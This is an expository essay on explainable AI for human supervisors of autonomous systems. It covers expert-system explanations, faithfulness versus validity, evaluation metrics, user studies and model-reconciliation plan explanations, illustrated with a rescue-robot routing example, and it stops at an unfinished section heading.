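# Correct but Hard to Follow: Explanations for Human Supervisors of Autonomous Systems

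## Why a correct explanation can fail the person who receives it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal people have set, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or software that draws up hospital rosters. Many of these systems work under a supervisor, a person who may approve, correct or stop what the system does. When the system does something unexpected, the supervisor needs to know why, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways for systems to explain their actions. Much of the field has judged these explanations by whether they are correct, but a supervisor can receive a correct and complete explanation and still not know whether to let the system carry on.

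### A true log that does not help

Suppose a robot is carrying a medical kit to someone trapped in the east wing of a collapsed building. Its supervisor has a floor plan and expects it to take the main corridor, a route of about 40 metres. Instead, the robot takes a 110-metre route through the loading bay. The supervisor asks for an explanation, and the robot's software sends a complete, accurate 300-line log of its planning, covering the map, the sensor readings, nine candidate routes and the score for each. The supervisor has half a minute to read it and decide whether to stop the robot before it enters a passage too narrow to turn round in.

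The log fails in four ways, and mending any one of them leaves the other three in place.

Line 212, the one that matters, gives the strain reading for the corridor floor as level 4, which means the floor may not hold the robot's weight. The line is true, but the supervisor cannot understand it because they have never heard of the strain sensor and do not know its scale.

Even a supervisor who knows the scale has too much to keep in mind. The log shows that the loading bay is the best route by comparing nine routes, each with a total added up from a dozen segments. That is about a hundred numbers, which software can compare almost instantly, but a person loses track of them somewhere in the second route.

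The order of the lines makes the explanation even harder to follow, because the software wrote them down as it computed them. The supervisor reads that the corridor is the shortest route, then that it is wide enough, then that it is clear of rubble, and by line 100 is fairly sure that the robot has made a mistake. The supervisor then has to reverse that judgment on reaching line 212.

The supervisor asked why the robot is not in the main corridor. An explanation of how the software ranks routes would not answer that question, even if it were short, well ordered and in familiar words.

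*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for conversation to what an autonomous system tells its user. The information should be true, of the right amount, relevant, and orderly and clear. The log is true but breaks the other three maxims. It breaks the one about amount by including far too much about segments and too little about strain. A colleague who understood the log would have told the supervisor that the corridor floor might not hold the robot, and the supervisor would have had twenty-five seconds to spare.

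### Faithful to the decision, or a good argument for it

Calling the log "correct" could mean two things. An explanation has faithfulness, also called fidelity, if it reports what actually produced the decision. It has validity if it gives a sound argument for the decision, one that ought to convince a well-informed person that the action is right. An explanation can have either without the other.

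MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, shows how an explanation can be faithful without being valid. It chained if-then rules and tried those relevant to a question in numerical order. The numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. Clancey gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and rule 543 concerns steroids, so if the program tries them in that order, it asks about the patient's drinking before the patient's medication. If a doctor asks why, the faithful answer is that 535 comes before 543, which does nothing to justify asking the questions in that order.

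Text that a programmer writes in advance can have the opposite problem, making sense but misdescribing what the program did. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that people can change a program's code and its stored explanations independently, so the two may not agree. For example, a program might lower the dose of a heart drug and display a stored sentence saying that high blood calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug. The sentence is medically correct and gives a good reason for caution in a patient with high calcium. But if someone has since rewritten the code to lower the dose based on age alone, the sentence misstates why the program lowered the dose.

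Some designers have deliberately let an explanation differ from the system's own reasoning. REX (Wick and Thompson, 1992) used a secondary component to reconstruct an argument for the conclusion, because that was easier to understand. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the field's history, mentions REX alongside a warning that justifications can deceive. For example, telling users that the best physicians in the country supplied the rules may persuade them to accept the advice without teaching them anything about where the program goes wrong.

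Both kinds of correctness are useful to a supervisor. To decide whether to let the robot go through the loading bay, the supervisor needs to know whether there is a good argument for that route. The supervisor also needs to know whether that argument produced the robot's choice when deciding whether to rely on the robot in the next building. Writers in the field often conflate the two. For instance, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with a model's decision logic in some deployments and with the source evidence in others.

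Neither faithfulness nor validity makes an explanation easy to follow. The robot's log is faithful, and a formal proof that the loading bay carries the lowest expected risk would be valid, but the proof could easily be longer than the log.

### The right explanation and the good one

Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, criticised earlier methods for producing the right explanation from the perspective of the explainer (the system that gives it) while ignoring whether it was a good one for the explainee (the person who receives it). Explainer-centred explanations are judged by whether they state the system's reasons correctly, while explainee-centred explanations are judged by whether the recipient comes to understand and how much effort that takes.

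They justify the distinction with a thought experiment in which the explainer gives its explanation to itself. The explanation would be both correct and perfectly understandable, because the explainer would use the same model to give it and to interpret it. "Model" here covers what each party believes about the situation, which actions are possible and what they cost, and the mental abilities needed to reason about all of this. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group at Arizona State University, adds that most earlier work had assumed the explainer and the recipient had the same model. Under that assumption, a correct explanation suits the recipient without anyone having to consider who the recipient is.

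A correct explanation can fail a human supervisor because the person has different information from the robot and a different capacity for processing it. Model reconciliation tries to close the information gap by correcting the beliefs that make a plan look wrong. The capacity gap is wide just where the supervisor most needs help, because people tend to send robots into situations that call for more computation than a human can manage. Limited capacity is also why Zhang and Zakershahrak care about the order in which information is given. In their example, a friend says that her car is ready and that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are shut.

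The rescue robot fits this account fairly well. The unknown strain scale is a difference in information, and the nine routes are a difference in capacity. The unasked question also comes from a difference in information, though less clearly. The supervisor asked about the corridor because it seemed the obvious route, given what the supervisor believed about the building.

In 2019 no experiment supported this argument. Zhang and Zakershahrak left tests with people to later work, and their evidence that a correct explanation may be a bad one is an appeal to the experience of parents. The argument still seems sound within its assumptions. It assumes that the explainer has an incentive to be understood, though they concede in a footnote that an explainer with reasons to keep the other party uninformed might be the more interesting case. The assumption that the robot's model is correct matters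 more for supervision. In the formal setting, an explanation is complete when it makes the robot's plan look best to the human as well. Zhang and Zakershahrak do allow that explaining may reveal a fault in the robot's model, and finding such faults is a large part of a supervisor's job. If the robot and supervisor share the same wrong map, for example, the supervisor can easily follow the explanation for a route that takes the robot into a flooded basement.

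### The expert systems that printed their rules

The complaint was about forty years old by then. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, were programs that stored specialists' knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and applied it to give advice. With only a little extra software, they could explain their advice by translating the rules they had used into English.

Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The user types WHY again, and it replies that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up rule 543, under which steroids count as evidence that *E. coli* or one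 of two other bacteria is causing the patient's meningitis. All three replies are true, but none explains that steroids impair the immune response, so that bacteria which normally live in the body can cause an infection.

One of MYCIN's rules forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules did not include this reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), a look back at the project, Clancey recalls puzzling over the rule in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but did not see why the rule was correct. When his team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. So a faithful record of how an expert decides may not include any reasons for the decision, and people can follow the same rules as an expert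 without understanding them.

Swartout found similar trouble in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Its explanations came straight from the code and from a record of each run, so they had to match what the program did. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, the explanation listed four steps. Three of them moved the word "myxedema" on and off internal lists to record why the program had made a reduction. The lower dose, which is what a doctor would care about, appeared only as a "factor of reduction" with the value 0.67. Swartout judged the list-keeping steps more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one.

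In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud as they went, and he answered the questions himself, in person. Some were about method, such as how the program arrived at its target for the amount of drug in the body. The old program could answer those. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program reduced the dose temporarily. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.) Others were about the meaning of a word. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function covered a patient whose kidneys were abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis, so they show that users ask such questions, but not how often.

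Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor from medical facts and general principles and recorded each step from the overall goal down to the code. A doctor could then ask why a line of the program was there as well as what it did. This approach aims to make explanations both faithful and valid, but it requires building the program this way from the start.

Moore and Swartout later called the older approach the "recap as explanation" myth. According to Mueller and colleagues, the text those systems produced might be true, but it was often something the user did not want to know or, worse, could not understand. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes this to the large number of rules and the obscure way the program selected them, and adds that rewording the rules does not help because users need a synthesis. In a ranking of 15 abilities that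 doctors wanted from a diagnostic program, explaining its decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth.

Bad explanations alone don't account for the failure of these programs, which also faced problems that even a perfect explanation would not have fixed. Mueller and colleagues also record that in MYCIN's day hospitals had no patient databases for the program to draw on and no terminals on the wards, and that a consultation took 20 minutes.

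By the early 1990s, researchers were listing fidelity as one of several requirements for explanations. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) defines fidelity as accurately reflecting the system's knowledge and reasoning. It separately lists naturalness (a coherent presentation, in the patterns people use), responsiveness (the ability to handle follow-up questions, since people who seek advice often do not understand the first answer) and sensitivity to what the user knows and wants. Swartout and Moore also listed fidelity and understandability separately.

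Moore and Paris also show that the requirements need not conflict. Their system advised programmers to replace one command in the Lisp language with another. It stored many differences between the two commands but reported only the one relevant to the user's goal of making the program easier to maintain. It then defined one technical term, because its record of that user showed that the term was new to them. The whole explanation came from the knowledge that the system itself used, although it included only part of that knowledge.

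### How people explain things to each other

Expert-system researchers learned about the people receiving their explanations mostly when those explanations disappointed them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019) instead draws on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to one another. Miller argued that most XAI work relied on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is. This is a problem because the people who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who does not.

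Miller's central finding is that people explain by contrast. Someone who asks why an event happened nearly always means why it happened rather than something else, though they often leave that alternative, called the foil, unspoken. In Miller's example, an imaginary program classifies pictures of insects and their relatives. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the legs are enough to answer the question. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program gives a completely different reason, which is that it classifies only arthropods.

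Contrastive explanations can help an overloaded supervisor because they can be both brief and complete. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between the two cases, not a list of every cause. "The corridor floor may not hold the robot" fully answers "why not the corridor?", even though it leaves out most of the planning. Completeness and brevity may seem to conflict partly because explanations answer a broader question than the supervisor asked.

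People also rarely expect the full cause of an event, which may stretch back indefinitely. They select one or two causes and treat them as the explanation. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities alone. They also explain in conversation, fitting what they say to what they think the other person believes. Miller stresses that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. That ought to worry anyone who wants software to select causes the same way, because a supervisor whose task is to catch errors may need the cause that people would ordinarily leave out.

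*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used self-driving cars to test how far findings about people carry over to machines. In the study, 54 participants watched 14 driving scenarios and explained what one of the cars did, and 382 others then rated the explanations. Raters judged explanations in terms of purpose ("the car stopped in order to let the pedestrians cross") significantly better than counterfactual ones ("if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped"). They also rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to be about purpose.

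This need not count against Miller. A counterfactual is a sort of contrast, but the purpose explanations were also given in response to a contrastive question, namely why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal". The raters disliked a particular form of sentence, which changes the circumstances and leaves out the car's alternatives. The ratings also measure how good an explanation seemed, and an explanation can seem good to someone who has misunderstood it. Gyevnar and colleagues do support the larger point. They criticise research that measures only fidelity, because different people can understand the same faithful explanation differently.

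Merhout and Inclezan built a working program that applies the contrastive idea to nurse rosters. It works out what would have happened if the scheduling software had not taken an action, looks for rules that the alternative would have broken, such as the minimum number of nurses on a shift, and gives the avoided violation as the reason for the action. They leave it to the person receiving the explanation to judge whether it is sufficient.

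### Putting the recipient into the definition

If the recipient decides whether an explanation works, the definition of "explanation" should arguably include the recipient. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and finds a recipient in all of them. The strictest requires an explanation to make any representative of a target group understand some aspect of the matter in a given context. Another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. Leue and colleagues prefer "contribute" because a single piece of information seldom settles everything, and they add a goal for the explanation to serve. Their revised definition of an explanation is provably correct information that measurably contributes to a representative of the target group understanding the matter, in a context and with a goal.

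This definition gives correctness and understanding equal weight, which most of the older work did not. But it awkwardly leaves no room for the ordinary idea of a bad explanation, even though Leue and colleagues grant that something can be an explanation without either property. They include both because explanations based on false information are undesirable. The definition works better as a standard for engineers to meet than as an account of what an explanation is. Their notion of correctness also combines faithfulness to the system with truth about the world, since a correct explanation has to follow from correct models of both the system and its surroundings. They concede that models of the surroundings are always idealised, and in a collapsed building that model is the one most likely to be wrong.

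In the definition, the recipient is a typical member of a group, with that group's background knowledge and processing ability. An explanation could satisfy the definition for rescue supervisors in general and still fail an exhausted supervisor at the end of a night shift. Nobody could tell whether the 300-line log counts as an explanation just by reading it. Someone would have to give supervisors half a minute with it and then check what they had understood.

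## How correctness, understanding and effort are measured

Researchers have to experiment on the software to find out whether the robot's log is faithful, and on the supervisors to find out whether they understood it and how hard they had to work. There are several ways to measure each of these, but all are indirect, and two measures meant to capture the same thing can give opposite results.

### Removing what the explanation calls important

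Most faithfulness tests apply to feature attributions, explanations that score each model input (a pixel, a word, a sensor reading) by how much it contributed to the prediction. One family of tests removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. If the model relied on those inputs, the change should be large.

Two tests of an explanation's correctness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can disagree. Comprehensiveness removes the inputs that the explanation names and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Sufficiency removes all other inputs and checks whether that confidence remains. Suppose a program marks a floor as unsafe if the strain reading is high or if a camera detects cracks, and on this floor both are true. An explanation that names only the strain reading fails on comprehensiveness, because without that reading the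 program still marks the floor as unsafe due to the cracks. The same explanation gets full marks for sufficiency, because the strain reading alone is enough for the program to mark the floor as unsafe.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, recast eight faithfulness measures in a common mathematical form and argue that they test different statements about the model. An attribution that marks the strain reading as important does not specify whether the decision depended on the reading or whether the reading was enough by itself to produce the decision. They think the explanation's use should determine which statement to test. For example, a supervisor who suspects a faulty strain sensor needs to know whether the decision depended on its reading.

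That advice helps less with choosing what to put in place of a removed input, which testers have to do because most models need a value for every input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the ranking depended heavily on the filler, such as black pixels, average colours or random noise. They proved that the same thing happens with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a danger score is three times the strain reading plus the crack length, and the readings are 1 and 5. Setting the strain to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting the crack length to zero lowers it by 5, so crack length looks more important. But adding the same small amount of noise to each reading changes the score three times as much through the strain, so strain looks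 more important.

Fillers also produce unusual inputs. A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the picture is odd, regardless of what the patches cover. None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested removed information without this side effect, though they built a new one that improved the trade-off. A variant of the test starts with a picture made entirely of filler and restores the important pixels. It ranks methods more consistently, but 80% of its score comes from pictures that are still far from anything in the training data.

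### Comparing the explanation with a known answer

The other family of tests avoids fillers by using cases where the tester knows what the explanation should be. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that this could mean either what determines the correct label in the data or what the model actually uses. The two differ when a model has learned a shortcut. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues aim for what the model uses. They build artificial data whose parts can be removed cleanly and record how the model's output changes, so their known answer itself comes from a removal test, run under unusually good conditions.

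Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran both kinds of test on the same explanations. They generated noisy time series, hid a pattern such as a pulse or a wave in each, and trained neural networks to tell apart two classes, one with a stronger or longer pattern than the other. In seven of eight datasets, explanations for the stronger or longer pattern overlapped better with its true location, but in six of the eight, explanations for the weaker or shorter pattern did better on the removal test. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

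The flaw may be in the overlap test rather than the removal test. When the pattern was a sudden step up, the attributions seemed to mark only the points where the line jumped. They overlapped poorly with the full pattern, but a network may need to detect only the jump.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes image benchmarks that give an explanation a high score for marking the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. If a model relies on the background, a faithful explanation would score badly on such a benchmark, even though that is the explanation a supervisor most needs to see. The paper also objects to removal tests, because many attribution methods also alter inputs and so share the tests' assumptions. It proposes measuring how well the inputs named in an explanation predict the model's output across real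 data, which requires neither fillers nor an answer key. However, an input that the model ignores can still predict the output well if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

### Predicting the decision and stating the rule

Measuring faithfulness does not involve human participants. The most common objective test of whether people understand an explanation is forward simulation, in which they use the explanation to predict what the system will decide.

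Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a forward-simulation experiment in which 200 people predicted whether an AI would put a jagged line in class A or class B. A heatmap highlighted the stretch of the line that supposedly decided its class, but did not show which feature of that stretch mattered. Participants had to work out from 20 practice rounds with feedback that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. They then made 20 predictions without feedback, about half of which they could get right by guessing. The lines were deliberately meaningless so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, as people who know birds could if they were predicting how a classifier labels bird photographs.

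Participants also described in their own words what the AI based its decisions on. Among the 51 who received fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Forward simulation can therefore give a good score to someone who has learned to predict the system's decisions but misunderstands how it works. Such a supervisor will have trouble noticing that the system's rule is bad.

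Asking people to state the rule leads to different errors. Some people can recognise a pattern they cannot put into words, especially in an abstract squiggle. Others may get credit for a lucky phrase, such as a brief mention of "peaks". Scoring the answers also takes judgment. The two coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before discussing the rest.

The simulated AI in this experiment was always right, so predicting its decision was the same as knowing the correct answer. A supervisor, however, usually knows what the system has decided and has to judge whether it is right.

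### Checking a solution against the clock

A more direct way to test that judgment is to show people finished solutions, some correct and some not, and give them a fixed time to say which are correct. Scoring is easy because the tester already knows the answers. The time limit matters because almost anyone could check almost any solution eventually, but the rescue supervisor has only half a minute.

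The overall percentage of correct judgments can be misleading. If 40 of 50 solutions are correct, a person who approves all 50 scores 80% without reading any. Accuracy should be reported separately for correct and wrong solutions, and for a supervisor, accuracy on the wrong ones matters more.

A person can also score well without following the reasoning. An expert may solve the problem independently and compare answers, while a novice may reject a solution because the final number looks implausible. The result also applies only to the time limit tested. People may score higher on a short argument than on a clearer but longer one when they have thirty seconds, and lower when they have five minutes.

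### Response time and workload

The simplest measure of effort is how long people take to answer. Response time is easy to record without interrupting them, but it is hard to interpret. People may answer quickly because the explanation was clear or because they gave up, and they may answer slowly because they were confused or thinking carefully. Response time is therefore informative mainly alongside accuracy. If two explanations lead to equally good answers but people take half as long with one, that one is probably easier to follow.

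NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, asks people to rate their own workload on a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale. People then choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings.

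The supervisor who had half a minute with the 300-line log might answer as follows.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 360 | 15 | 1,140 |

The weighted score is 1,140 ÷ 15 = 76. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which is 60. Studies of people sitting at screens often drop physical demand as well, which raises the plain average to 70. So one supervisor's ratings for one task can give a score of 60, 70 or 76. Totals are even harder to compare, because 350 points is 58% of the maximum on six scales and 70% on five. Two explanations can still be compared within a study if everyone answered the same questions, but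 scores from different studies often can't be.

The questionnaire also covers the whole task, so it cannot separate interpretive effort, the work of using the explanation to understand the decision, from the strain of time pressure or a badly designed screen. Like any self-report, it depends on people being able to judge their own state.

### Whether people know what they have understood

Asking people whether they understood an explanation would take much less effort than testing them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) examined whether asking is enough. They used reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and trained them to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving,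 and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated their confidence each time.

The table groups "confident" and "very confident" answers together.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
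|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the video. With the reward summary, they did better than guessing overall because of the agents that were trying to lose a life. Only those agents had negative rewards, so participants could identify them from the minus sign.

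With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones. The exception was the "very unconfident" group, where four of the five answers were correct. With the reward summary and the heatmap, confidence had little relation to accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that with the sentence about the next action, people did worse the more confident they were. Their figures support this only at the two extremes of confidence, which had 9 and 48 answers. At the levels in between, accuracy was 29% or 30%.

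The ratings of whole explanations would mislead a designer more. People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with the sentence were little better than chance. They rated the reward summary lowest for understanding, though it came second in accuracy.

Response time was not a much better guide. Correct answers took longer than wrong ones for the sentence about the next action, but the other three explanations showed no clear difference. With four tests, there is roughly a one-in-nine chance that luck alone would produce at least one result that strong.

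The sentence and the heatmap were designed to explain a single action, which may reveal very little about a goal. Some participants also said that the task or the explanations confused them. Confidence can hardly reflect understanding when nearly everyone is guessing. But the participants who guessed did not know they were guessing, and they were confident in about half of their answers. Baer and colleagues also found, in the experiment with jagged lines, that self-ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings can show which explanation people like, but they cannot replace a test of understanding, especially when the explanation is poor and a supervisor most needs a warning.

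### Rating the inputs before there is an explanation

An explanation that mentions a strain reading doesn't help someone who has never heard of one. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that could catch this problem before anyone builds the system. It applies to tables of data, where each feature is one column, such as income or cholesterol. People rate their agreement with eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one. Some statements concern the feature itself ("I know what this feature measures"), and others ask whether it is a sensible basis for the prediction.

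Rossberg and colleagues drew up the statements from earlier research, revised them with experts and lay people, and recruited 1,440 people to rate features from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half of the sample to find which statements belonged together and the other half to check the grouping. The grouping held, and two groups fitted far better than one. Both versions met most of the usual standards of fit, but the numerical version exceeded the limit on one measure of error (0.092 against 0.08), which Rossberg and colleagues attribute to the small size of the statistical model.

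This validation shows that the statements are internally consistent, but nobody tested whether people who claim to know what a feature measures are right. Three of the statements also come close to measuring approval, including one about whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome. Someone who understands well how a lender uses postcodes but thinks it unfair could therefore give the feature a low score for understandability.

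Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) first used the scale in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. For each of two datasets, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five best-understood features from a longer list of informative ones. To predict who smokes, for example, the second model used age and weight where the first used an enzyme level and serum creatinine. The two models were almost equally accurate on each dataset. On the smoking data, both scored about 75%, while a model with all 24 features had averaged 83%, so limiting the models to five features may have reduced accuracy more than the choice of features did.

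When participants rated the explanations one at a time, the difference between versions was too small to distinguish from chance. When asked which of two side-by-side explanations they understood better, they chose the version with familiar features 185 times out of 300 for a dataset on telephone customers and 200 times out of 300 for the smoking data. Side-by-side choices are more sensitive to small differences, but they also record what people believe they understood. An explanation that mentions weight instead of creatinine may only feel easier, and the experiment did not ask anyone to predict what the model would do.

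## Explaining what the supervisor believes wrongly about the task

A supervisor may understand every word of an explanation and still think the robot has chosen badly, because the supervisor's beliefs about the building are out of date. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced model reconciliation for such cases in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They called most earlier plan explanations a soliloquy, because the system justified its plan only by its own model of the task.

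### The robot's model and the supervisor's

The method applies to planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A planning model describes the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The starting state lists the facts that are initially true, such as where the robot is and which corridors are clear. The goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if it fails to reach the goal, and the optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

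Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that can topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. In the robot's model, both are preconditions of the action "move" and effects of the action "tuck". To carry a block to another location, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. Someone who doesn't know the preconditions sees no point in tucking and expects three actions instead of four.

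The robot works with its own model and with an estimate of the person's model of the same task. It breaks each model into separate statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", so that it can compare the two. An explanation is a set of changes to the statements in the person's model, and it must meet two conditions:

- Every change must agree with the robot's model. The robot may add a statement only if its own model contains it, and remove one only if its own model lacks it.
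- The changes must bring the robot's plan closer to being the best plan in the person's eyes. Let H be the person's model before the changes and H′ the model after them. Let cost(H) be what the robot's plan costs according to H, and best(H) what the cheapest plan costs. Then cost(H′) − best(H′) must be smaller than cost(H) − best(H).

An explanation is complete if it closes this gap entirely, so that cost(H′) = best(H′) and the person's corrected model contains no cheaper plan.

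### Four routes to the east wing

Suppose the rescue robot must choose the fastest of four routes to the injured person. The supervisor believes that A takes 12 minutes, B 8, C 10 and D 14, and so expects the robot to choose B. In fact, rubble blocks B and C, A takes 15 minutes and D takes 20, so the robot chooses A.

The two models differ in four places, counting each wrong time as one difference, so the robot could give any of 16 sets of corrections, including the empty one. The table shows what the supervisor believes after some of them.

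| What the robot has told the supervisor | A | B | C | D | Best route to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 | B |
| B is blocked | 12 | – | 10 | 14 | C |
| B and C are blocked | 12 | – | – | 14 | A |
| B and C are blocked, A takes 15 | 15 | – | – | 14 | D |
| B and C are blocked, D takes 20 | 12 | – | – | 20 | A |
| All four facts | 15 | – | – | 20 | A |

At first, route A looks to the supervisor 4 minutes slower than the best route. If the robot reports only that B is blocked, the supervisor switches to C and the gap shrinks to 2 minutes. This report counts as an explanation, but an incomplete one. Reporting that B and C are both blocked closes the gap. No single correction can do that, so this pair is the minimally complete explanation, meaning the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

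The supervisor still has the wrong times for A and D. With those times, A looks faster than D, so the explanation works for now. But if a colleague later mentions that A takes 15 minutes, D will look a minute faster, and the supervisor will have a reason to stop a robot that is on the best route. Adding D's true time prevents this, because A then looks faster than D whether the supervisor thinks A takes 12 minutes or 15. The explanation is now monotonic, meaning that no further correction from the robot's model can overturn it. These three corrections are the smallest monotonic explanation, called the minimally monotonic explanation.

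The protection covers only facts already in the robot's model. If a rescue crew clears the rubble from B, that change will rightly overturn any explanation for taking A.

Chakraborti and colleagues also describe two cruder methods that need no search. One reports only the differences that concern actions in the robot's own plan. Here, it would tell the supervisor that route A takes 15 minutes, which is true and about the right route but widens the gap from 4 minutes to 7. The other reports every difference between the models. That explanation is always complete and monotonic, but in a badly damaged building it could be as long as the 300-line log.

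A minimally monotonic explanation need not contain the minimally complete one. For the Fetch, the shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Someone who later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step. The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by giving two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, and leaves out the requirement that the arm be tucked. If all actions cost the same, the person can still think the robot could have crouched instead of tucking at the same cost, because a complete explanation only has to rule out lower-cost plans.

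### Finding the smallest set of corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. For each set, it finds the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops when that plan is no better than the robot's. In the four-route example, all four single corrections fail, and the search ends with the pair about B and C. To save time, the software first tries corrections that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects.

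To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the software starts from the robot's model and looks for corrections it can leave out. Leaving out A's true time does no harm. Leaving out D's true time makes D look faster than A, and leaving out either blockage makes a shorter route seem open. If a correction can't be left out, the software can skip every larger set of omissions that includes it. Checking 5 of the 16 possible models is therefore enough to show that A's time is the only fact the robot need not mention.

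Chakraborti and colleagues tried both searches on standard planning problems, creating the person's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's. In four block-stacking problems, the models differed in ten places, but a complete explanation needed only two or three corrections and a monotonic one needed three to five. In four delivery problems, the models differed in five places, and both kinds of explanation had to correct four or five of them.

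The searches were also slow, because the software has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections it tries. For one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. A faster version replaces the full check with simpler tests, such as whether the plan the person expected would now fail. On two delivery problems it gave three corrections where the smallest complete explanation has five, so it must have left the person with a plan that looked better than the robot's.

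### True corrections and the false beliefs they leave

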